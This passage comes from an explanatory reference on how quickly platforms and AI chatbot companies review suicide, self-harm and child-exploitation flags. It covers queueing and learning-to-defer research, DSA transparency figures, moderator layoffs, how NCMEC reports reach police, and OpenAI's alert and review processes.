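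The right order also depends on how much harm waiting does. A standard rule in queueing theory ranks each case by the harm per minute of delay, divided by the time a review takes. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) explains that this rule fits content moderation badly because the harm depends on how many people will view a post, which is uncertain and can change while the post waits. For viral content, Facebook tried a score that multiplied predicted views by a weight for sensitive topics. That formula would put Dana's chat last, because nobody else was going to see it.

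The standard rule also fails in cases like hers for another reason, which is that each minute matters a great deal until the intervention window closes, and after that a review can't prevent the harm. A queue that ranks by severity alone may send a reviewer to a terrible case from three hours ago while the harm in a slightly lower-ranked case can still be prevented. Ranking by time remaining would avoid this, but the software would have to estimate how long each window lasts, and the studies of suicidal crises give little reason to think it could.

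### Sending fewer cases to people

In related research called "learning to defer", computer scientists study when software should decide a case itself and when it should pass the case to a person. Much of the early work assigned a fixed penalty to each referral, as though a reviewer were always available. Lykouris and Weng added a queue of cases waiting for review. They describe a common practice in which software removes posts above one harm score, keeps posts below a lower one and sends everything in between to reviewers. Because both cut-offs are fixed, reviewers get too many cases at busy times and too few at quiet ones.

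Lykouris and Weng's alternative compares two losses for every post: the harm expected if the machine's decision stands for as long as the post is visible, and the delay one more review would add for later cases. They estimate the delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. The post goes to a reviewer only if the expected harm is larger. They prove that relying only on AI, or only on people, can leave a loss that grows in proportion to how long posts stay visible. Under their rule, the guaranteed limit on the loss grows with the square root of that time, so it rises tenfold when posts stay up a hundred times as long.

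Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply the idea to a language model backed by human experts. The system sends a question to the experts when the expected penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the penalty for deferral, which includes the extra waiting it causes, so it accepts riskier answers from the model when the experts are busy. In an invented case with no further questions to come, the penalty is 100 points for a wrong answer, one point for an expert review, and one point per round for each waiting question. The experts finish one question every two rounds on average. With an empty queue, the best policy is to defer whenever the model is less than 98% likely to be right. The cut-off falls to 80% with nine questions waiting and 50% with 24.

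Saketos and colleagues tested their method on mathematics problems and medical exam questions. Accounting for the queue didn't help when experts could finish each question before the next one arrived. Once questions piled up, a version that ignored the queue did much worse.

Both papers also address the problem that any flagging system learns only from the cases people review. If the software is confident but wrong about some kind of message, it stops sending those messages to reviewers, and nobody corrects the error. Saketos and colleagues therefore have the system use worst-case estimates for kinds of answers it has little evidence on, so it sends more of them to experts early. Lykouris and Weng set aside a little review time for cases chosen for what the system can learn from them, with no more than one waiting at a time. A crisis service could do something similar by having reviewers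 read a small sample of low-scoring conversations, though this would reduce users' privacy somewhat.

These models treat the human as always right. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead lets a reviewer's accuracy vary with the amount of work already done, and sets upper and lower limits on workload. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), the system learns who is good at which kind of case while keeping to each one's long-run capacity. With either change, someone still has to decide how much weight to give a mistake. That decision is fairly harmless for an exam question, but for a suicidal teenager it means someone at the company must decide how many minutes of other people's waiting would justify leaving her case to the software. If mistakes are given a low enough weight, almost any staffing level will look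 adequate.

The result also depends on what the software does with the cases it keeps. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, a question that doesn't go to an expert still gets an answer. If a chatbot company's default for an unreviewed flag is a caring reply and a helpline number, more people get those on a busy night instead of a phone call to a parent. If the default is to close the flag, the same rule leaves the most people without any response on the busiest nights, when the most people are in trouble.

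## How long do social media review queues take?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires large social media companies to publish how many moderators they use, how much they automate and how long they take to handle certain kinds of report. Snap, TikTok and Facebook publish median times ranging from one minute to 16 hours. Much of that gap arises because the companies time different things.

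### What the medians measure

Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives worldwide times for Snapchat. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the EU, and Social Media Today, a trade news site, gives a figure for TikTok.

| Platform and period | Cases timed | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Snapchat, July–December 2025 | Self-harm, reported by users | 1 minute |
| Snapchat, same period | Self-harm, found by software | 9 minutes |
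| Snapchat, same period | Child sexual exploitation, from either source | 3 minutes |
| TikTok, July–December 2025 | User reports of illegal hate speech | 3.05 hours |
| Facebook, January–June 2025 | Illegal-content notices from trusted flaggers | 8.4 hours |
| Facebook, same period | All illegal-content notices | 9.2 hours |
| Facebook, same period | Orders from authorities to act on illegal content | 16.2 hours |

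Facebook's 9.2 hours is the clearest measurement of a human queue, because people review all of these notices except duplicates, which get the original decision. But it is a poor guide to emergencies, because more than half of the 654,000 notices from users concerned defamation, intellectual property or privacy. Meta also sorted by subject 401 notices from trusted flaggers, which are organisations that a national regulator has approved to report illegal content. Of those, 254 were about fraud, one was about child exploitation imagery and none was listed under self-harm. Someone who taps "report" on a friend's suicidal post is usually not filing a legal notice, and Meta gives no median time for those reports.

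Facebook measures its response time from the notice to the first action. If a notice lists two posts and Facebook deals with one in 24 hours and the other in seven days, the response time is recorded as 24 hours. The measure also excludes the time before the notice, which was 29 minutes in the Christchurch attack.

Snap's times are much shorter, but software takes some of the actions, and Snap credits automation and better prioritisation for its recent gains. The median of one minute is therefore weak evidence of how fast a person can read a case. The median also covers only cases in which Snap took action. Users sent 356,875 reports about self-harm, and Snap acted 39,437 times. Some reports will have been duplicates, but nobody outside the company knows how long the rest waited or how many were wrongly dismissed.

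Snap's response times run until it acts against a post or an account. Snap also sent suicide-prevention resources 38,503 times in those six months and can alert emergency services, but it doesn't publish how quickly it does either. Deleting a teenager's post after five minutes may protect other people who would have seen it, but it doesn't get the teenager help.

### The slow tail

Some cases take far longer than the median. Social Media Today reports that TikTok reviewed 88.7% of user-flagged content within 24 hours, so about one flagged item in nine waited more than a day.

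Snap's figures also imply that at least 12,400 of its user-reported self-harm cases, nearly a third, took about five minutes or longer, although their median was one minute. The overall median for self-harm was five minutes across 54,023 actions, so about 27,000 took roughly five minutes or more. Only 14,586 of the actions began with Snap's software, so even if all of those were slow, the other 12,400 or so slow cases must have come from user reports.

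A median published for a broad category can hide much longer delays in some of its subcategories. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company calculates the median for a broad category, such as the protection of minors, by taking the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many reports each contains. Suppose two subcategories have ten reports each and a median of one hour, and a third has a thousand reports and a median of 40 hours. The published figure would be one hour, even though about half of all the reports took 40 hours or more.

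Progress can also be hard to judge from a single overall figure. TikTok (2025) announced that it had cut its median response time to trusted flaggers by 20 hours in the first half of 2025. The earlier median was therefore at least 20 hours, for a channel that received only 82 reports in six months.

Wrong decisions add delays that no median includes. In the first half of 2025, people who had reported Facebook posts appealed 1.94 million times after Facebook left the posts up. Meta removed 190,252 pieces of content after these appeals, about one for every ten appeals. Its median time to decide an appeal across Facebook and Instagram was 0.9 hours. For the removed content, the full delay was the time taken by the first review, the reporter's decision to appeal, and the second review.

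### Languages and night shifts

Meta listed 7,932 reviewers for the EU's official languages in mid-2025, shared between Facebook and Instagram. Two thirds of them worked in Spanish or Portuguese, and those teams also review content from outside the EU. German had 635 reviewers, Danish 23, Finnish 22, Estonian and Latvian three each, Maltese one and Irish none.

Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes about 5.6 people, assuming the working hours used earlier for a crisis team. Denmark's 23 reviewers could keep about four on duty at a time, covering two platforms and every kind of violation. Three Estonian speakers could not keep even one on duty around the clock, so an ambiguous message written in Estonian at night might well wait until morning. Meta has about 4,600 more reviewers worldwide for content that needs no language skills, such as nudity, but they can't help much with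 an indirectly worded suicide note.

In May 2024 the European Commission said that X, formerly Twitter, had cut its moderation team by almost 20% since its previous report and reduced its coverage from 11 EU languages to seven.

### How fast moderators work

Facebook's software sends reviewers both user reports and posts it has flagged itself. It ranks them by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules. The posts it prioritises include those about suicide and terrorism. Reviewers often specialise in a region or a subject such as child safety.

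The best-known account of how fast moderators work is Casey Newton's *The Trauma Floor* (2019), an investigation for The Verge of a contractor's site in Arizona. A moderator there spent less than 30 seconds on each post and judged up to 400 a day. The accuracy target was 95%, which would allow 20 mistakes in a day of 400 posts. A second worker checked a sample of the decisions, and a decision counted as accurate if the two agreed, even if both had misread the post.

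The account is seven years old, and software now handles many of the simple posts that made such speeds possible. Even so, the job is very different from crisis review, where 400 cases would take 67 hours at the ten minutes per case assumed earlier. A reviewer may be able to recognise a beheading video in thirty seconds, but finding an earlier warning like Dana's takes longer.

### How much is automatic, and how often it is wrong

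TikTok's systems handled 93.8% of violating content in the EU without human review in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today. On Facebook, software made 81% of the 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the first half of 2025. Nearly half of those removals were spam; excluding spam, the automated share was 66%. Software made 77% of removals for child sexual exploitation, 68% for suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, and only 11% for violence and incitement, where context matters a lot.

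Error rates depend even more on what a company counts:

- TikTok says that 97.6% of its automated decisions were confirmed as correct. For the first half of 2025, TikTok had given an accuracy rate of 99.2%, but the two figures may not measure the same thing.
- Meta later reversed 4.1% of automated actions across Facebook and Instagram. For ordinary posts on Facebook, the rate was 10.7% in English, 23.1% in Italian and 24.7% in Maltese. Even the lowest of the 24 languages, Slovenian at 5.9%, was above the overall figure, presumably because the overall figure also covers fake accounts, which Facebook closes by the million.
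- According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* puts wrongful removals at under 0.1% of all content. Both can be true, since most posts break no rule and stay up.

These all measure wrongful removal, which matters because the accusation can be serious. Users complained 55,618 times about Facebook removals for child sexual exploitation, abuse or nudity, and Facebook restored 25,689 posts, although some of the restorations may relate to complaints from an earlier period. The restorations are a strong argument for having a person check before anything worse than a removal happens.

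For someone in danger, a missed post is worse than a wrongful removal, and missed posts are much harder to count. Reversal rates depend on someone appealing. A user whose post is removed has a reason to appeal, but a teenager whose cry for help goes unnoticed will probably never know there was a decision to appeal. None of the error rates above comes from checking posts the software didn't flag.

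### Replacing moderators with AI

Thousands of reviewers have lost their jobs since the start of 2025. Telus, which moderated content for Meta in Barcelona, laid off 2,062 workers there in 2025 after Meta ended its contract, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). A union is asking a court to cancel the layoffs. Social Media Today reports that Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in the company's next report. Compared with the previous six months, reports of child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026 rose about 22% on Instagram and fell about 17% on Facebook.

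TikTok has made similar cuts. In 2025 it dismissed moderation teams of about 300 people in London, 300 in the Netherlands and 150 in Germany, according to *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026). In July 2026 it announced plans to cut 667 jobs in Ireland, 40% of its staff there, mostly in the department that handles safety for Europe, the Middle East and Latin America. The union says specialists in child abuse material, grooming and self-harm are among those at risk. TikTok is also creating 320 jobs, so the net loss will be about 300, according to *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (The Irish Times, 2026).

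*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites the Financial Times for Meta's target of having AI handle 90% of its review tasks by the end of 2026, up from half in June. The headline refers to staff, but the target is a share of tasks, and the share of staff could be quite different.

Meta argues that its new systems are faster and more accurate. Meta (2026) says in early tests they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. They work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas coverage was previously limited to about 80 languages, and Meta can add capacity in any of them as needed. For an Estonian teenager at night, that could be an improvement on three reviewers. Meta also says people will keep a key role in the most serious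 decisions, such as reports to the police. But none of the test results it lists concerns suicide or grooming.

Critics have better evidence about wrongful removals than about missed emergencies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, points to research on biased training data and on languages with little data. It also grants that automation can spare people from seeing disturbing material. Glismann (2026), in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, reports that Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, found the platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases. This count doesn't show the overall error rate, because people who take a dispute that far are likely to have unusually strong cases. A former Meta trainer told Burne (2026), in *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children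 safe*, that human reviewers remain essential, though this is an informed opinion and not a measurement.

Waiting times depend on how the company uses the hours it saves. If AI's share of cases rises from 50% to 90% and the total stays the same, the number left for humans falls by four fifths. If the review team shrank by less than that, reviewers would have more time for each case, though the remaining cases would be harder. If it also shrank by four fifths, reviewers would be as busy as before and the queue would probably be slower, because smaller teams need proportionally more spare capacity.

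### Legal deadlines

Laws set a few fixed time limits, which give an idea of what legislators think a platform can manage.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Limit | What the platform must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation on terrorist content (2021) | A removal order from a national authority | One hour | Remove the content or block it across the EU |
| US Take It Down Act (2025) | A valid request from the person shown, or someone acting for them | 48 hours | Remove the intimate image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |
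| Turkey's Law No. 5651 | A request from someone whose privacy or personality rights a post violates | 48 hours | Respond to the request |
| DSA, Article 18 | Awareness of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | "Promptly" | Inform the police or judicial authorities |

The first two rules require the platform to remove content. Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* describes the Turkish rule as a duty to respond, so a refusal within 48 hours may satisfy it. A platform can comply with Article 18 of the DSA just by alerting the police, although other parts of the DSA may still require it to deal with the post.

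Platforms can act quickly under the one-hour rule because an authority has already found the content and judged it to be terrorist, which leaves them little to review. Even if an authority had sent an order the moment the Christchurch attack stream began, the platform could have lawfully waited until well after the 17-minute broadcast ended to comply. The rule would have been more useful against copies of the video.

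The Take It Down Act could help a sextortion victim whose picture is already on a public platform. It also makes threatening to post such a picture a crime, but it sets no deadline for platforms to respond to a threat.

Article 18 comes closest to escalation as this reference uses the word, but it applies only to suspected crimes. Attempting suicide is generally not a crime in Europe, so the article would not normally cover someone who threatens only themselves. It also doesn't specify when a company becomes "aware". If that happens only when a person reads the flag, a slow review queue also delays the legal duty.

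The DSA requires timely handling of ordinary notices of illegal content but sets no deadline in hours. Snap promises trusted flaggers an answer within 48 hours. In a discussion published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU-backed child-safety initiative, the company said that this limit is for complex cases that need more information and that its median response time is much lower.

### Measured times against the intervention windows

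Only Snap's review times are short enough for harms that unfold in minutes, but half of the self-harm cases that software found still took nine minutes or more. That is too slow for someone who goes from decision to attempt in under five minutes.

A median of nine hours is too slow when serious harm can happen within a few hours. Jordan DeMay died less than six hours after the first message from the account that extorted him. If sextortion reports waited as long as Facebook's legal notices, at least half would still be unresolved after nine hours. Suicidal intent can change within two or three hours, so even TikTok's median for hate speech would leave a reviewer with out-of-date information. A platform that prioritizes suicide and child exploitation may respond much faster, but Facebook's published medians don't list those categories separately.

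Nearly all the measured times are short enough for moderators to intervene in grooming that leads to a meeting weeks later, or in abuse repeated over months. In these cases, the problem may be how the work is divided. If each moderator sees a single message for 30 seconds, each can correctly decide that it breaks no rule, and the statistics then show a series of fast, accurate decisions even though nobody has read the whole conversation.

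## What happens to a child-abuse report after it leaves the platform?

Removing a picture doesn't stop an adult from abusing a child at home. Someone outside the company has to find the child, and in the United States that search starts with a report to a clearinghouse, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

### From the company to a detective

American companies have no legal duty to look for child sexual abuse material, but once they know of an apparent offence, they must report it through the CyberTipline, which NCMEC has run since 1998. NCMEC tries to work out where the suspect and the victim are and forwards the report. Most American cases go to one of 61 Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, regional groups that support local police. The task force investigates the report, hands it to a local department or closes it. If NCMEC cannot determine a location,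 the report goes to federal agencies.

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for the year, and those from companies contained 61.8 million files. Five companies sent more than three quarters of the total. The public sent about 170,000 reports, including about 5,700 from victims.

NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports to police as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. That is about one report in 400, or 145 a day. Its staff identified them using company warnings, internal alerts, and their own reading of chats and files. The figure doesn't show how quickly police responded or how many children they found.

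More than 10% of company reports, over two million, had too little information for NCMEC to tell where the offence took place. Amazon's AI division may account for about half of these, since it sent 1.1 million reports about suspected abuse images in AI training data, with nothing in them that would help police find an offender or a victim. Most reports from Character Technologies and X.AI, which both make chatbots, also lacked a usable location. NCMEC says that reports from Amazon's AI division and X.AI improved significantly in early 2026.

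NCMEC also sorts reports into "referrals", which contain enough information for police to act on, and "informational" reports, which contain too little or concern an image that has gone viral. It counted 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. These add up to more than the 21.3 million reports it received, perhaps because some went to more than one agency, so neither count gives an exact share of the total.

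Most of this work falls on police outside the United States, because 77% of reports concern users abroad. About 1.9 million reports were linked to a particular American state. If all of those went to the 61 task forces, each would receive an average of around 31,000 a year, or 85 a day.

### Two reports that look the same

The fullest account of what happens next is *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford Internet Observatory study based on interviews with 66 people at platforms, NCMEC, police forces, courts and charities. Respondents thought the CyberTipline was enormously valuable, but many also thought police were missing children they could have rescued.

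A single task force detective may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year. At about 1,800 working hours a year, that leaves 54 minutes per report, including time for any subpoenas needed to establish which police force should handle the case. A full investigation takes far longer. One officer described six months of search warrants, interviews and device examinations for one report, and doubted that extra detectives would help much without more people to do that work.

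Detectives therefore have to choose between reports, and the study's main finding is that they often have little information to guide them. Two reports may each describe one person uploading one known image, with nothing to show that one will lead nowhere and the other to a man who is abusing a child. One respondent said that officers "hold their finger up in the air to feel the wind". A report about a single image once led to five arrests, including that of a man who was selling his own son for abuse. Many detectives give priority to names they recognise, such as those of registered sex offenders or local teachers, but this doesn't help them find abusers nobody has heard of.

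Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah (2024), in *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, imagine a detective who finds eight new reports one morning:

- Two concern decades-old images of children who are now adults, and look identical in importance.
- One contains a horrific new video, but after half an hour the detective realises that it concerns a suspect whose case has already gone to another force.
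- Three contain the same well-known meme, which is illegal to share but shows a child who needs no rescue. Closing them takes 15 minutes.
- One has a file that the detective may need a warrant to open. After the warrant comes through, it turns out to be the meme again.
- One contains a chat in which someone is extorting a child. The detective sends it to local police, who can contact the family that day if they are free.

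The sextortion report is the only one of the eight in which an hour's delay clearly matters, and the detective recognises it within a few lines because the company included the chat. Other companies leave out the uploader's internet address or don't tick the box that marks a likely meme. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* attributes these omissions to high staff turnover and to executives who won't assign engineers to fill in the form properly. A report's usefulness also depends on who receives it. One local officer called 90% of the reports he got "garbage", while an officer in a well-funded department thought very few were unusable.

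Companies also sometimes leave their staff's suspicions out of reports. One officer told Grossman and colleagues about reports in which a list of password changes suggested that someone had hacked the account. He felt obliged to investigate the account's owner anyway, because the company hadn't said that it suspected a hack. Some platform employees leave out such suspicions for fear that a wrong guess would damage a prosecution. Others include them and ask police to verify them, which the researchers consider a sensible compromise. A human reviewer's opinion is most useful in cases like these, and adding it to the report takes one sentence.

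NCMEC also struggled to keep engineers because technology companies pay more and often hired them away, which slowed improvements such as linking reports about the same suspect. Legal limits on its use of cloud services kept it from using some machine-learning tools.

Some of this has changed. In *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Pfefferkorn (2024) listed the improvements in the first hundred days after the study, which she had co-written. The most important was the REPORT Act, a federal law that raised the minimum time companies must keep reported material from 90 days to a year. Under the old minimum, police often reached a report after the company had deleted the evidence. An industry group also published a free guide to writing a useful report.

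The same law requires companies to report the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking, which increases the number of reports. Enticement reports rose 158% in 2025, to 1.4 million, and trafficking reports rose 323%. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* attributes the rise in trafficking reports to the new requirement, which reveals cases that companies previously did not have to report. Detectives now have four times as long before the evidence disappears, but they also have many more reports to read.

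### Why it matters whether a person opened the file

Much of the detection relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters that software computes from files. When a company's reviewer decides that an image shows child abuse, the company stores the image's hash. If another user uploads the same image, the hashes match and the software can send a report without anyone looking at it.

That missing review can create a legal problem for a detective. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a judge's warrant before they search private papers or files, but it doesn't bind private companies. Under the private-search doctrine, police may repeat a private party's search without a warrant if they go no further. In the leading case, *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a freight company opened a damaged package, found white powder and called a federal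 agent. The agent could look without a warrant because he learned nothing that the employees didn't already know.

The private search doctrine applies easily when someone at the company has viewed the file. Wisconsin Law Journal's *Fourth Amendment-Private Search Doctrine* (2026) summarises a case in which a Google employee looked at the flagged images before reporting them, and the officer then viewed the same files.

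The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided *United States v. Wilson* in 2021. In June 2015, Google's software had matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments to known abuse images and reported them automatically. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened the attachments. An agent in San Diego opened them without a warrant, then used a detailed description of them to get a warrant for Wilson's account and later one for his home. Officers found thousands of images, and a court sentenced Wilson to 11 years.

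The appeals court threw out the conviction for two reasons. The agent had learned something new by seeing what each image showed, since Google's report gave only a category for each one. He had also intruded further on Wilson's privacy than anyone before him, because no person had looked at these files. The government argued that a Google employee had once viewed identical images. The court replied that the evidence didn't show they were identical, and that viewing another person's copy would not have ended Wilson's privacy in his own files. A California state court had approved the same search a year earlier.

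Other federal appeals courts are split on this. The Second and Fourth Circuits have sided with the Ninth, while the Fifth and Sixth allow police to open an exact match without a warrant. The Eleventh Circuit joined the Fifth and Sixth in July in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026). It reasoned that two files with the same hash are the same file, so an officer who opens the match learns nothing material that Google's reviewer didn't already know. The disagreement is partly about technology. In *United States v. Johnson*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., pointed out that Google's tool for videos also flags altered copies and partial matches. In those cases, an officer could well see something that no reviewer has seen. The court left the question open. A petition in *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026), which arose from a hash-matched video on Snapchat, was listed for the U.S. Supreme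 Court's conference of 28 September 2026.

Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that the company hasn't viewed, so the San Diego task force now always gets one. Grossman and colleagues found that many other forces do the same, even where no court has required it. Some federal staff seek a warrant even when the company has ticked the box saying that it viewed the file, because they suspect that some companies tick it if anyone has ever seen a copy. The warrant requirement can also cover chat logs that a company attaches without reading, which matters in grooming and sextortion cases. American police may search without a warrant in an emergency, but an unopened file gives them little evidence of one.

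NCMEC's analysts don't open unviewed files either, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that NCMEC counts as part of the government. NCMEC also avoids telling companies what to search for, since that could turn their voluntary searches into government searches.

A company employee who opens a file before reporting it can therefore spare a detective a warrant application, even if the employee only glances at the file and confirms what the software found. The doctrine depends mainly on whether a person looked and what that person saw. Looking at all 61.8 million files reported in 2025 for thirty seconds each would take about 330 full-time people across the whole industry, and more if they watched the videos through. Companies of this size can afford that. The stronger objection is that those people would spend their days looking at child abuse, much of it in pictures that someone has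 already classified. Only 48% of the images reported in 2025 were unique.

### One report, from upload to confession

The Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Lowers* (2026) contains an unusually complete record of one report. On 20 September 2019 someone uploaded 156 files to Google Drive, all of which matched known abuse images. A Google reviewer opened 31 of them, and the company reported all 156 within three days.

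| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Google detects and reports the files | 20–23 September 2019 | 3 |
| NCMEC reviews the report and forwards it to Bedford County, Virginia | 23 September–29 October | 36 |
| The report waits at the sheriff's office | 29 October–16 April 2020 | 170 |
| An investigator traces the internet address to Chesapeake, another Virginia city, and closes the file | 16 April–13 May | 27 |
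| Chesapeake police get warrants, watch the house and search it | 13 May–12 October | 152 |
| Police in North Carolina find the uploader, who confesses | 12 October–8 December | 57 |

The process took 445 days, and Google's part took less than 1% of that time. The longest stage was a wait, which ended with the discovery that the report was in the wrong place. When police searched the house in Chesapeake, they found a couple with children aged 8 and 13, and no abuse material. The couple's 21-year-old son, Nico Lowers, had moved to Raleigh. The court's account doesn't suggest that he had abused either child, but for more than a year the police could not have known whether he had.

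The warrant question added almost nothing to this delay. The detective in Chesapeake opened at least three unviewed files without a warrant, and the court held that she needed one. She had already applied for a warrant for the whole account by 27 May, two weeks after the file left Bedford County, so applying earlier might have delayed her by a few days. The slowness of the investigation helped Lowers's conviction survive, because the evidence against him turned up months later, after several other events had intervened.

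Legal uncertainty created extra work in *United States v. Johnson*. Google's software sent 19 reports about Stephen Johnson's files in October 2020, and a detective first read them that December. He opened three or four videos and drafted an application to search Johnson's account. A prosecutor, unsure whether the detective had needed a warrant to view the videos, told him to set that application aside and apply for a warrant to open the files he already had. The judge refused the second application, saying that no warrant was necessary. The detective then viewed the remaining files and returned to his application to search the account. Police arrested Johnson in October 2021, a year after Google's reports.

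Two cases that reached appeal courts can't establish how long reports usually take, and neither involved a child police knew was in danger. Grossman and colleagues heard that even a straightforward warrant delays the sorting of reports, because an officer must apply for it before learning whether the file is a serious case or a meme. When eighty reports arrive in a day, the delay in sorting them probably does more harm than the delay to any one report.

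### More reports and more children

AI companies are adding to the number of reports. The table shows what OpenAI reported to NCMEC in the first half of each year. The first row comes from TechStory, the second from OpenAI's report for that period and the third from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

| January–June | Reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
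| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

Reports rose 79-fold between the first two periods and by another 69% in the third. The amount of content rose only 23-fold between the first two, so part of the jump comes from how OpenAI divided the content into reports. OpenAI also says it may send several reports about one user or one image, and that it counts follow-up reports on the worst cases. *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* points out that a company that improves its detection, or lowers its threshold for reporting, will send more reports even if its users behave as before.

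OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends combining reports by user or incident where feasible, instead of sending one report per file. OpenAI's own reports in early 2026 still averaged about one piece of content each, though an average can't show how the company put individual reports together. The paper also recommends that AI find and rank suspicious activity and that people review it before a company reports it. If each review took ten minutes, as assumed earlier for crisis reviews, checking OpenAI's 700 reports a day would take about 27 full-time reviewers, not counting time spent on flags they reject. That is a small team for a company with more than a billion users, and it could remove many false reports before they reach a detective.

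More reports don't necessarily mean that police reach more children. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that its totals measure neither the number of children abused nor the number of cases police open. Suppose a task force receives 1,000 reports a year and can fully investigate 100, and 50 of those 1,000 reports each involve a child whom an adult is abusing. If detectives can't tell the reports apart, their 100 investigations will find about five of those children. If the number of reports then doubles and ten of the new ones involve such a child, the same 100 investigations will find only about three of the 60 children. Closing the extra thousand reports would also take about 83 hours at five minutes each, the pace of the three memes.

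Better information can reverse the result. If the reports contained information that made detectives twice as likely to pick a real case as any other, the same 100 investigations would find nearly six children among the 2,000 reports. Extra reports can supply that information, for instance when two companies report the same man. Simply sending fewer reports would also lose cases like that of the father selling his son, which began with a report that looked trivial.

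The evidence on outcomes is thin. Grossman and colleagues cite estimates that 5% to 7.6% of the reports sent to task forces lead to an arrest. One task force officer estimated that 3.8% of his state's reports in 2022 led to the rescue of a child or to help for a child facing sextortion. This is one officer's estimate for one state, from before the REPORT Act and most of the growth in reports from AI companies, and there is no good reason to expect the rate to hold while reports grow faster than the number of detectives. If it did hold for the 1.9 million reports traced to American states in 2025, police would have rescued or helped about 72,000 children, or fewer if several reports concerned the same child. The interviews about backlogs are not recent either, as they date from 2023 and early 2024.

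Software might help detectives choose which reports to investigate. Several companies already sell tools that compare new reports with old ones, match profile pictures and rank reports by similarity, which would have caught the duplicate suspect in the imagined morning. Ranking by danger is harder, because a program will give two identical reports the same score unless it has other information, such as whether the uploader's internet address has also appeared on file-sharing networks known for abuse material. The program also needs to be trained on the outcomes of past reports, but police have no legal duty to tell NCMEC how a case ended. The training data would therefore include few outcomes, and none for reports that nobody investigated.

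## How well do AI chatbot companies' alerts and review teams work?

Chatbot companies have no equivalent of NCMEC to which they can send a suicidal user's case. Their own staff decide whether to alert anyone, usually a parent or a friend. OpenAI has described its process in posts since August 2025. Journalists, a former employee and a child-safety nonprofit have looked at how parts of it work in practice.

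### What OpenAI says it does

As of August 2025, if OpenAI's systems detected someone planning to hurt others, a small team reviewed the conversation and could ban the account or, when the threat was serious and imminent, contact the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. Those users instead got a sympathetic reply and a helpline number.

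Earlier that year, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not self-harm, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

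Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. His parents' lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm without intervening, according to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people”*. If that is right, the software was detecting the danger, but no person was assigned to read the flagged messages. By November, OpenAI was searching conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm, and parents with linked accounts could receive alerts.

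In April 2026, OpenAI gave a fuller account of its reviews, mostly about violence. A trained reviewer reads the flagged message, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The most serious cases get an in-depth investigation that uses structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity.

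Trusted Contact, the version for adults, followed in May 2026. The user picks one other adult in ChatGPT's settings, and that person has a week to accept the invitation. Either can end the arrangement later.

| Situation | Who reviews it | Whom OpenAI may tell | Stated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user may be planning violence | Trained reviewers, then investigators in serious cases | The police, if the risk is imminent and credible | A ban "immediately" after the decision |
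| A teenager with a linked parent shows acute distress | Trained reviewers | The parent | Alert within an hour |
| An adult with a Trusted Contact may be at serious risk of self-harm | A small, specially trained team | The contact | Review in under an hour |

Both one-hour figures are targets, and they have different endpoints. OpenAI says it will "strive" to finish reviewing a Trusted Contact case in under an hour. A company representative told Tech Times UK that the company had committed to sending parents their alerts in less than an hour. Neither target covers the time before the software raises a flag or the time before somebody reads the alert. Those two periods made up most of the delay in Dana's case.

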